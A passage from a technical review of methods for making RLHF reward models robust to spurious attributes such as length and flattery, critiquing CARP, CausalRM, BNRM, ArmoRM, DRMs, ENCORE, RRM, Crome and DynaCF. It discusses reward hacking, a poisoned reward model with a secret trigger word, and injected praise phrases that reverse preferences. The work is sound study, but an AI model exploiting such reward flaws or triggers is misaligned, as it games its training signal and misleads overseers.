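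The normal model is more plausible for ranking responses than for measuring how far apart they are. In one published example, a plain answer to "Are tacos a Mexican food dish?" has an error of 0.7713, and a gushing rewrite has 0.7767. With 4,096 coordinates and a variance fitted to errors of this size, the difference of 0.0054 is about 14 nats. The plain answer would then make the prompt over a million times more probable than the rewrite does, even though both are about tacos. The coordinates' errors are probably far from independent.

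### What the decoder detects

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more flattering without changing its facts. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. For a decoder trained with one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, or 83.3% with four times as many prompts, so training on several responses per prompt seems to help.

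However, a score that was independent of artefacts would favour the original over the rewrite about half the time. The 87.7% shows that the score penalises added padding and flattery, which may be useful but is different from ignoring them. Lu and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the score and response length, but they measured it across prompts, so, as with ODIN, the correlation can miss a length preference within pairs.

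The decoder had a lower error on the chosen response than on the rejected one in only 48.7% of pairs. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the score complements human labels and doesn't copy the annotators' biases. It also shows that the score is a weak measure of quality, since a wrong solution to an equation reveals the equation as well as a correct one does. Without the sparse autoencoder, the decoder agreed with annotators 60% of the time. Lu and colleagues count the move towards 50% as an improvement, but losing a valid sign of quality would produce the same change.

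### Adding the score to the preference loss

CARP then trains a reward model with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [S(chosen) − S(rejected)]).

If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative, and the reward model must produce a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. If the chosen response has the higher error, the term is positive and the pair has less influence. Lu and colleagues prove that the best reward under this loss is the ordinary reward minus k · S. The trained reward model works without the decoder.

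The size of k affects how the method should be understood. Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 for their 9-billion-parameter model and switch the term off when the difference in errors exceeds 0.005. The table shows how these settings affect a pair with a reward gap of 0, if k applies to errors on the published scale.

| Error of chosen minus error of rejected | Added to the gap | Pair's effect on the weights |
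|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | −64 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 64 | almost 0 |
| 0.006 | 0 (switched off) | 0.50 |

CARP therefore works much like a filter. It trains at full strength on pairs where the decoder agrees with the annotator and ignores most pairs where they disagree, except those with the largest disagreements. The term k · S would dominate the ordinary reward if training continued to the minimum of the loss, but in practice it doesn't because it is active only in the second of two passes over the data.

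### When a refusal looks off-topic

CARP needs the threshold because of refusals. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house. "I can't help with that" is the right response, but it could follow any of thousands of prompts, so the decoder cannot recover the request from it. The decoder could recover the request perfectly from a step-by-step guide to burglary. The harmful response therefore scores higher, and without a threshold CARP would ignore the annotator's correct label.

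Lu and colleagues varied the threshold for a 2-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Threshold | Safety | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no added term | 83.2 | 72.5 |
| 0 | 78.0 | 73.9 |
| 0.005 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| 0.01 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| 1 | 65.7 | 66.8 |

A threshold of 1 almost certainly never switches the term off, since the errors in the taco example are below 0.8. So without a working threshold, CARP is much worse than ordinary training. By Lu and colleagues' definition, a threshold of 0 is the strictest setting in the table, although they describe it as having no threshold. It keeps the term only when the chosen response has the lower error. That setting already achieves most of the overall gain, so the benefit seems to come mainly from the extra weight on pairs where the decoder and annotator agree.

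The threshold is a crude way to recognise refusals. It switches the term off for the roughly 7% of training pairs with a large difference, whatever the cause. If an annotator had preferred the gushing taco answer to the plain one, the difference of 0.0054 would have been enough to switch it off. Safety accuracy also stays below that of ordinary training at every threshold, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. Whether a refusal is right depends on the prompt, but a measure of shared content can't detect this dependence.

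### CARP's results

Lu and colleagues started from Gemma-2 and trained the reward models on 70,000 preference pairs. They compared CARP with ordinary training and with their own adaptation of RRM, which trains on artificial pairs.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, ordinary | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| 2B, RRM | 96.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
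| 2B, CARP | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |
| 9B, ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| 9B, RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| 9B, CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

For the 9B model, CARP raises overall accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. Chat Hard improves at both sizes, as one would hope from a method that emphasises the prompt. But most of the 9B model's overall gain comes from Reasoning, which makes up nearly half of the pairs. Both responses in a reasoning pair usually address the problem, so a weaker preference for length or style may explain this gain better than closer attention to the prompt. CARP beats RRM by 0.9 points with the larger model and trails it by 1.0 with the smaller. Differences of a point mean little here, because the table has no repeated runs and Lu and colleagues chose k by its RewardBench accuracy.

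In a Best-of-N test with eight candidates per prompt, a mild form of optimisation, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the selected responses were 3% shorter.

A test with rewritten responses gives clearer evidence. When the 9B reward models compared a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary model preferred one length about 75% of the time, while CARP's preferences split 48 to 52. When both versions were long but one drifted off topic, the ordinary model preferred the relevant version in 50.0% of cases and CARP in 64.2%. CARP made the reward more sensitive to relevance in this test, but it still preferred the off-topic version in more than a third of cases.

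### Causal and non-causal parts

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward model's representation. Its method, CausalRM, extends InfoRM's random latent vector. It computes a "causal" vector with 128 coordinates and a "non-causal" one with 512 from the final hidden state, and only the causal vector determines the reward.

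The training loss has four further parts besides the usual preference loss. Two KL penalties, each with a weight of 0.001, limit the information in the two vectors. A reconstruction penalty requires the vectors together to reproduce the original hidden state. Finally, an adversary, a small linear layer, tries to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector. The adversary learns to predict well, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail, so the loss for the rest of the model is

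preference loss + 0.001 · (both KL penalties) + 0.001 · reconstruction error − 0.05 · adversary's loss.

When the longer response wins 80% of the time, the adversary could use any length information in the non-causal vector to predict the label, so training pushes length out of that vector. The reconstruction penalty favours keeping length somewhere, and the preference loss favours keeping it in the causal vector. Only the KL penalty on the causal vector opposes this, and by the rule derived earlier for InfoRM, a weight of 0.001 removes only attributes that agree with the label less than about 52% of the time. The objective therefore separates attributes by whether they predict preference, which places spurious attributes that do so on the "causal" side.

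The experiments are more favourable than this argument suggests. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in a dialogue dataset. The phrase carries 0.46 bits about the label, more than length does in the 80/20 example. At test time, they added it to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data for an ordinary reward model, 4.0 points lower for InfoRM and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM. One possible reason is that the adversary's reversed gradient also reaches the underlying language model, where it may suppress easily detected cues, but Yang and colleagues don't test this.

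They trained reward models for mathematics and for dialogue, three times each, starting from 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. GoalRM, one of the baselines, trains the representation to distinguish responses that reach a goal from those that don't. The table gives accuracy on preference pairs and, in the last two columns, the percentage of correct answers from policies trained with PPO. "Other" means datasets not used in training.

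| Reward model | Maths | Maths, other | Dialogue | Dialogue, other | PPO, maths | PPO, maths, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | – | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.8 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

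CausalRM has the highest average in every column, beating the next best method by 1.1 to 2.6 points. InfoRM collapsed under PPO largely because its policies stopped putting the final answer in the required box, so the collapse is weak evidence about how well InfoRM scores mathematics. In dialogue, Qwen3-Max rated CausalRM's policy better in 55% of comparisons and the ordinary policy better in 12%. Results from two other judge models also favoured CausalRM.

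Yang and colleagues tested the reward more directly by changing only the final boxed answer of correct solutions to a wrong one. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model and 29% for InfoRM. Among correct solutions to these problems, CausalRM's average reward also varied less with length than ODIN's, even though ODIN explicitly targets length.

The division into two vectors is less clearly responsible. Yang and colleagues report that removing it lowers accuracy on mathematics by 4.0 points, but the results without it match InfoRM's on every benchmark, and InfoRM used a KL weight of 0.1, so this comparison probably also changed the weight a hundredfold. The evidence that the adversary matters is better, because removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, to slightly below that of an ordinary reward model.

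### Sparse factors that can only add

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) splits the reward into many small contributions. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄,

where θ measures how strongly each of 1,024 factors is present in a response and Φ gives each factor's weight across the whole dataset. Neither can be negative. The model treats both as random and adds a penalty to the preference loss:

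loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η · [KL(θ) + KL(Φ)].

The KL terms measure the distance from gamma distributions, which favour values near zero. Duan and colleagues hope that few factors will be active in any response and that spurious factors will get weights near zero. But as in CausalRM, a spurious factor can remain if it predicts the labels. The penalty is also a hundred times weaker here, with η at 0.00001.

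Non-negative weights also mean that a flaw can never subtract from the reward. For example, factor 343 responds strongly to "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" as an answer to "How do I blow up a balloon?" Its activation of 0.97, multiplied by its weight of 0.0302, adds 0.029 to the reward for this needless refusal. In the interpretation that Duan and colleagues generated with GPT-5, factor 343 also responds to harmful instructions. This means the factor doesn't separate good refusals from bad ones, and the other factors must make that distinction.

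Duan and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public datasets. They started from two generations of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Base model and number of pairs | Ordinary | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 40,000 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
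| Gemma 2, 40,000 | 75.7 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Gemma 2, 400,000 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

BNRM clearly improves on ordinary training, but it is about level with InfoRM, so most of the gain doesn't require non-negative factors.

The evidence on length is contradictory. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong response is the more elaborate one, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%. Accuracy on the Easy pairs rose by 6.5 points, to 82.9%. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs therefore grew from 43 points to about 47, whereas it should have shrunk if BNRM favoured elaborate responses less. Here too, the correlation across prompts is a poor predictor of preferences within pairs.

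For policies trained with PPO, Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting policies. They average their own results over eight benchmarks, but their baseline averages are identical to those that Li and colleagues reported for nine. Over the same eight benchmarks, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points, and TriviaQA accounts for two thirds of the larger gain, much as it did for DIR. On 50 difficult prompts, two human experts preferred the first trained policy to its starting policy by an average of 51% to 31%.

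### Why the data cannot say which factor is which

All three methods give names to latent variables, and there is a general reason to doubt such names. Suppose two hidden quantities, a and b, are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Define

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

The quantities a′ and b′ are also independent and standard normal. A model built on them can generate exactly the same data as one built on a and b, even though a′ and b′ each mix a and b. If a is relevance and b is wordiness, no amount of unlabelled data can show that a and b are the right pair. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2019 and concluded that separating hidden factors requires assumptions about the model and the data.

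Preference labels only help find what predicts preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives an example from robotics. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison is between a large red box and a small blue one. A reward for size and a reward for redness fit these labels equally well, but they score a large blue box differently.

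Duan and colleagues claim that BNRM's factors are mathematically unique, apart from their order and scale. They cite results on splitting a matrix into non-negative parts, but their model splits a single number. If two factors each have a weight of 1, a reward of 3 could come from activations of 3 and 0, of 2 and 1, or of 0 and 3. Sparsity rules out 2 and 1 but doesn't distinguish between the other two. When Duan and colleagues repeated training with other random seeds, another base model and another dataset, four of seven groups of factors reappeared every time, which is evidence of some stability but not of uniqueness.

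Yang and colleagues prove that a representation can recover the causal factors, up to a reversible transformation, if the data come from several environments. The spurious factors must vary enough between environments, and the learned representation must have the same distribution in all of them. In the robot example, a second environment with large blue boxes would expose the reward for redness. But CausalRM's loss uses no environment labels and has no term that makes the representation's distribution the same across environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to the method as trained.

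CARP has a better source of outside information, because the prompt itself indicates which features of a response reflect intent. In return, it assumes that the response's embedding is a sum,

embedding = f(intent) + g(artefacts),

and that the artefacts are independent of the prompt. Length violates this assumption whenever some prompts ask for essays and others for one-line answers. The decoder can then use length as a clue to the prompt, which is reasonable for users who asked for an essay. The sum also has no place for features whose meaning depends on the request, such as an apology that suits a complaint but not a maths question. And correctness counts as an artefact if it varies independently of the prompt.

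Even if these assumptions hold, CARP's theorems don't show that the score is unaffected by artefacts. Averaging over many responses can keep artefacts from distorting the decoder's weights, but a new response still has its own artefacts. The bound on their effect includes a term that doesn't shrink with more training data. The proof also requires the same features to stay active when artefacts change. With 131,000 features, its bound on the probability that the active features change is below 1 only if the weakest active feature exceeds the strongest inactive one by about ten times the typical size of an artefact's effect.

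Hwang and colleagues ask people for the missing information. Each preference comes with a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", which a language model turns into a vector. Their method splits the representation of the robot's behaviour into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it. It then trains the first part to explain the preference, and one version also trains the second to contribute equally to both options. On robot tasks where the spurious cue changed after training, this raised reward accuracy to up to 1.5 times that of the baselines. A similar method for language models would need annotators to give their true reasons for each choice.

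## Splitting preference into several dimensions

The methods so far separate a part of the reward, or of the information behind it, in order to remove it or give it less influence. Other researchers split the reward into parts that are all meant to count, such as helpfulness, safety and style:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_R r_R(x, y).

The question is then how much weight each part deserves, for which prompts and for which people.

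### Weights that depend on the prompt

An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. A linear layer on top of Llama-3 8B predicts 19 ratings of a response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network takes only the prompt as input and gives each rating a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

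Suppose answers are rated only on helpfulness and safety, and one answer beats another by 1 point on helpfulness but loses by 1 on safety. For a dangerous request, with weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, the reward gap is −0.6. For a maths problem, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the gap is 0.9. The prompt can therefore reverse the ranking by changing the weights, even when the ratings stay the same.

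Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, chosen so that the adjusted rating is uncorrelated with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset. This doesn't guarantee that the final reward is uncorrelated with verbosity, because the weights used to combine the ratings change from prompt to prompt.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone. RewardBench tested it on new prompts, not new users. ArmoRM also learned from additional datasets, so the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

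### Components without rated attributes

Ratings for 19 attributes are expensive to collect. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract the parts from ordinary preference pairs instead. Their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) start from an existing model's embedding of each prompt and response, and compute for every pair

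z = embedding(chosen) − embedding(rejected).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at a right angle to the first, and so on. Each direction serves as a reward that scores a response by how far the response's embedding lies along that direction. PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so both a direction and its opposite are candidate rewards.

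For a new user, the method computes the preference loss of each component alone on a few of that user's choices. Component i receives the weight

kᵢ = exp(−lossᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−lossⱼ).

A component with a loss of 0.2 gets about 1.6 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.69, which is the loss from guessing.

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA by expanding the preference loss for small reward gaps, and conclude that the best reward direction is roughly a principal component. The argument assumes that the differences z average zero, and it leaves a constant unspecified. That constant is −1/4, and its sign matters. For a direction w, the average of log σ(w·z) is then approximately

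−0.69 − (variance along w) / 8,

so among directions of equal length, the best is the one with the *least* variance. Ordinary preference training relies mainly on the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, which the argument sets to zero.

The annotators' choices also hardly affect the components. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, which changes the covariance matrix only through centring. PCA therefore finds the main ways in which paired responses differ, regardless of which one people preferred. Information about preferences comes from the new user's examples and, if the embeddings come from a reward model, from that model's earlier training.

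Luo and colleagues ran PCA on 550,000 preference pairs and kept 100 components. They tested these components on RewardBench, using 15 examples per category to set the weights, and on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), using 5 examples for each of five attributes such as humour and scientific rigour. The table shows accuracy in percent. For "Random directions", the researchers replaced the components with random vectors, weighted in the same way. Where they tried two kinds of random vectors, the table shows the better result.

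| Source of embeddings | Benchmark | One trained head | Random directions | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | RewardBench | 73.3 | 78.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemma 2B reward model | RPR | 71.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RewardBench | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | RPR | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B language model | RewardBench | 75.9 | 77.0 | 83.0 |
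| Gemma 2 9B language model | RPR | 74.6 | 63.0 | 79.6 |

DRM is best in every row, but the trained head was not fitted to any of the examples used to set DRM's weights. Random directions are the fairer comparison because their weights were set using those examples. For the Gemma 2B model, they achieve about 70% of DRM's gain, so much of the benefit there comes from fitting weights to the test category. In the other rows, the choice of directions matters more.

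The prompts in both benchmarks were new to the method, but the "new users" were benchmark categories. Preferences in a category where the funnier answer always wins are much more consistent than any person's.

### Uncorrelated components can be dependent

PCA guarantees that the components are uncorrelated across the data. This is weaker than independence, which requires zero mutual information. Suppose three kinds of pair are equally common and have these values:

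| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second component | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Both components average zero, and so does their product, so they are uncorrelated. Their variances differ, so PCA would return these two directions. But the first component's value determines the second's, so their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the second component's entire entropy. Dropping the first component would therefore leave information about it in the second.

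The components also do not match named attributes one to one. With the Gemma 2B model, the same component was the most accurate for humour and tied for most accurate for user-friendliness. The weights fitted for storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87, so the benchmark's attributes overlap.

### Experts that specialise by prompt

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, train the components together with the weights. Their reward model has several linear heads, called experts, and a router that weights them according to the prompt. With ordinary training, the router used all the experts almost equally and they behaved alike. The researchers therefore added three penalties. The first encourages the router to concentrate its weights for each prompt, the second encourages equal use of the experts across prompts, and the third discourages correlation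 between the experts' reward gaps.

The first two have an information-theoretic meaning that the paper doesn't mention. If π(x) is the router's weights for prompt x, the penalties at equal strength reward a high value of

H(average of π(x)) − average of H(π(x)).

This is the mutual information between the prompt and an expert drawn with the router's probabilities. The penalties therefore make the choice of expert depend on the prompt. The third penalty limits only correlation, so the experts' reward gaps can still be statistically dependent.

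On the SHP dataset, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, but the experts specialised in recognisable topics such as cooking and fiction. They were also easier to recombine. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a model on a separate dataset, froze its experts and adjusted only the router, using 50 examples for each of seven RPR attributes. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties. ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points, so attributes with clear names are not necessarily useful for representing new preferences.

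The gain was much smaller on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of individual users' preferences. The model with penalties gained 2.5 points, while the one without them lost 0.7.

### A test with real annotators

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, used two datasets that record which person made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. They gave each user a reward direction of the form

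shared direction + personal deviation,

and fitted both parts to embeddings from a released reward model. On Community Alignment, this raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 3.0 points over the original reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero afterwards changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the whole gain came from the shared direction.

The result was similar for 60 people whose choices were not used in the fitting. The shared direction beat the original reward model by 2.9 points. Fitting a personal deviation to five of a person's choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than the shared direction alone, and using up to 50 choices never made them better.

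The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. For artificial users with planted tastes, a single direction was right on 52% of pairs, while each user's own direction was right on 91%. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker, or take a form their model can't represent. PRISM also has a median of only 15 test pairs per person. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume DRM's gains on benchmark categories would carry over to people.

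They also found an error in the released code of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could tell them apart by punctuation in both the training and held-out pairs. Correcting the format reduced LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

### Weighting safety rules by entropy

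*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings for specific safety rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding toxic language. The researchers had Llama3-70B rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on each of ten rules. They measured each rule's accuracy as how often the human-preferred response got the higher rating. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations between entropy and accuracy of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two source datasets.

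ENCORE trains a reward model to predict the ten ratings and gives rule k the fixed weight

w_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ / τ),

where H_k is the entropy of its ratings and τ is 2 by default. A rule whose entropy is one unit higher gets about 61% of the weight. Computing the weights requires no further training and no preference labels.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained network that sets the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other four changed by at most 2 points. The paper also reports an improvement from 77.7% to 83.1% with a second base model. But the same five task scores appear for a different experiment in the extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), with an average of 87.3%, so at least one of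 the rows must contain an error.

These tests used new prompts, but no new users and no policy trained on the reward.

The explanation offered is that entropy is highest when all ratings are equally common, which resembles random guessing. But a rule can use all ratings equally often and still assign them correctly. Suppose one rule gives 1 to the better response in every pair and 0 to the worse. Half of its ratings are 1 and half are 0, so it has the highest entropy possible with two values, yet it is always right. Another rule rates every response 0.9. Its entropy is zero and it is useless, but ENCORE would give it 1.4 times the weight of the perfect rule. (The constant rating would do no harm, since it cancels in the reward gap.)

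High entropy therefore doesn't always mean low value. A rule's ratings can't carry more information about the preference label than their own entropy, so a rule with very low entropy reveals little about preference. A rule is made unreliable by the entropy that remains once the label is known. The paper's theorem doesn't account for this distinction. It describes a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher, which assumes that high entropy means low value instead of proving it.

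The correlation is still real for these rules, and in the extended version it also holds with a smaller model as rater (−0.94) and with 20 rules (−0.89). One possible reason is that some rules are rarely relevant. The extended version highlights the high entropy of one of the ten rules, which asks a response to condemn violence. Most responses have no reason to do that, so the rater may score them almost arbitrarily on this rule. The rule could be essential for a prompt about an attack, but ENCORE gives it a low weight there too, because its weights don't depend on the prompt.

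When labels exist, as they did here, a developer could instead weight the rules by their measured accuracy. The published comparisons don't include this option.

### Finding features that make preferences unstable

It may also make sense to give a component less weight if it is sensitive to small changes in the text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features that respond when a change in wording reverses a correct preference. BiasReducer instead ties an autoencoder's features to named attributes.

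The researchers made such changes in three ways. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most influenced the score, over up to 15 rounds. In other pairs, they added a warning to the better response and praise, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. For a deliberately poisoned reward model, they inserted its secret trigger word into the prompt.

They then trained a classifier to recognise reversed pairs. They also trained a correction, which adds a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features to the original score. The table gives percentages for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's harmlessness data. "New variant" means paraphrases by Claude or added phrases with a different vocabulary, neither of which was in the training data.

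| | Paraphrase | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct preferences reversed | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Detection accuracy from hidden states | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| Detection accuracy from sparse features | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Detection accuracy from sparse features, new variant | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| Reversals corrected | 20.5 | 81.3 |
| Reversals corrected, new variant | 17.8 | 68.7 |

The advantage of sparse features over hidden states is consistent with the data processing inequality, even though the autoencoder computes its features from the hidden states. The researchers averaged both over all the words in a response before classifying them. The autoencoder works on each word before this averaging, so it can preserve a brief signal that averaging the hidden states would blur.

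The correction works well against added phrases but poorly against paraphrases. A second method, which suppresses the 200 features that the changes activate most, restored 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs for this model. On the poisoned model it restored 35.4%, but suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%, so the selected features don't explain the paraphrase failures. Some of the reversals caused by added phrases may be reasonable, because a response that warns readers it may be misleading is arguably worse.

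The main tests used held-out pairs with the same kinds of change as in training, and only the Skywork model was tested on the new variants. On the new prompts of RewardBench 2, the correction barely changed that model's accuracy, which was 87.0% before and 86.4% to 87.5% after. The experiments didn't test new users or optimise a policy against the corrected reward.

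## Whether decomposition generalises better than simpler remedies

A developer can also make a reward model rely less on spurious attributes without splitting the reward, for example by adding artificial preference pairs, reweighting existing pairs, merging scores that barely differ or collecting better data. If these remedies work as well as splitting, its added complexity is hard to justify.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

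*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the baseline in several of the experiments described earlier, distinguishes a signal that depends on the prompt from artefacts that depend only on the responses. Mao and colleagues make much the same distinction, but *RRM* changes the data instead of the reward. It adds to each preference pair the four responses from two other, randomly chosen pairs. Under the original prompt, the six responses form eight new pairs of an on-topic and an off-topic response, in which the on-topic one counts as chosen, and six pairs of two off-topic responses, which count as ties.

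The new pairs weaken the link between artefacts and preference. If chosen responses tend to be long, for example, long responses chosen for other prompts now also appear as rejected ones. Most of the new pairs are too easy for a model to learn much from, so the researchers train an ordinary reward model and test it on half of them. They keep a pair only if the predicted probability differs from the correct one (0.5 for a tie) by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so about a third of the new pairs they tested passed the filter.

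RRM averaged 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for ordinary training, gaining 14 points in Chat Hard but losing 4 in Reasoning. Policies trained with DPO improved more. Their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and their responses were 29% shorter. ODIN, which separates out a length score, reached 48.3% in the same comparison and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31). Leaving out the ties hardly changed RRM's results, so most of the benefit came from the pairs with one off-topic response.

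Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the artificial pairs removes the influence of artefacts on preference, but a counterexample shows that this claim can't hold in general. Suppose a reward model gives every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 points plus 0.01 per word. It fits all the artificial pairs almost perfectly, because on-topic responses win by at least 10 points and two off-topic responses tie. Yet it still favours the longer of two on-topic responses, which is the comparison that matters in use.

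Mao and colleagues' measure would also miss most of this preference. If the on-topic responses differ by 100 words, the gap is 1 under the true prompt and 0 under random ones. Averaging the true prompt and four random ones with equal weights gives a prompt-free gap d of only about 0.2. RRM's shorter responses suggest that real models don't fully learn such a rule, but neither method rules it out.

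### Rewriting responses to be better or worse

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add more informative pairs. Their method, Crome, uses a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to list the qualities that should decide a comparison, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite responses so that they are better or worse in one of these respects. Each original and its rewrite form a new pair with a known winner. As in RRM, two responses under an unrelated prompt count as a tie. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

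All the models in the table were trained on the same original dataset. The figures are RewardBench percentages for models that give each response a single score.

| Base model | Average: ordinary | Average: RRM | Average: Crome | Chat Hard: ordinary | Chat Hard: RRM | Chat Hard: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 46.3 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
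| Gemma-2 2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 49.3 | 53.6 |

Crome has the best average in each row, and its largest and most consistent advantage over RRM is in Safety, at 6 to 11 points. In Chat Hard, where details of the prompt matter most, it trails RRM for the two larger models. Crome also uses Gemini's judgement of what makes a response good, which gives it an advantage neither of the other methods has. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, Crome still beat RRM by 2.6 points in a related setup, so its advantage doesn't depend on a model as strong as Gemini.

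Srivastava and colleagues then had each reward model choose the best of N responses, and GPT-4 compared the choices. Against RRM, Crome won 28% to 14% at N = 4 and 45% to 22% at N = 32, with the rest ties. Crome won about twice as often as it lost at both settings, so its advantage held under stronger selection but showed little sign of growing. Its results against the ordinary model were almost the same, which suggests that RRM gained little over ordinary training in this test.

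### Weighting pairs by their sensitivity to style

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, add no training pairs. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response to remove formatting, padding or stock phrases while keeping its content. If the reward gap changes a lot, the reward model probably relies on style for that pair. DynaCF gives the pair the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where s is the average change in the gap plus a penalty for rewrites that leave the chosen response with the lower score. If removing bold text reduces a gap from 2.0 to 1.4, for instance, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4 of its usual weight.

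DynaCF resembles Mao and colleagues' selection, but it changes the response's style rather than the prompt. Both methods recompute their measure as the reward model changes, and this updating improved accuracy in DynaCF's experiments. With weights computed once, before training, a model based on Qwen3-4B scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. With weights updated throughout, it scored 73.1%. Most of this gain came from the Hard pairs, on which accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on Easy pairs stayed almost constant.

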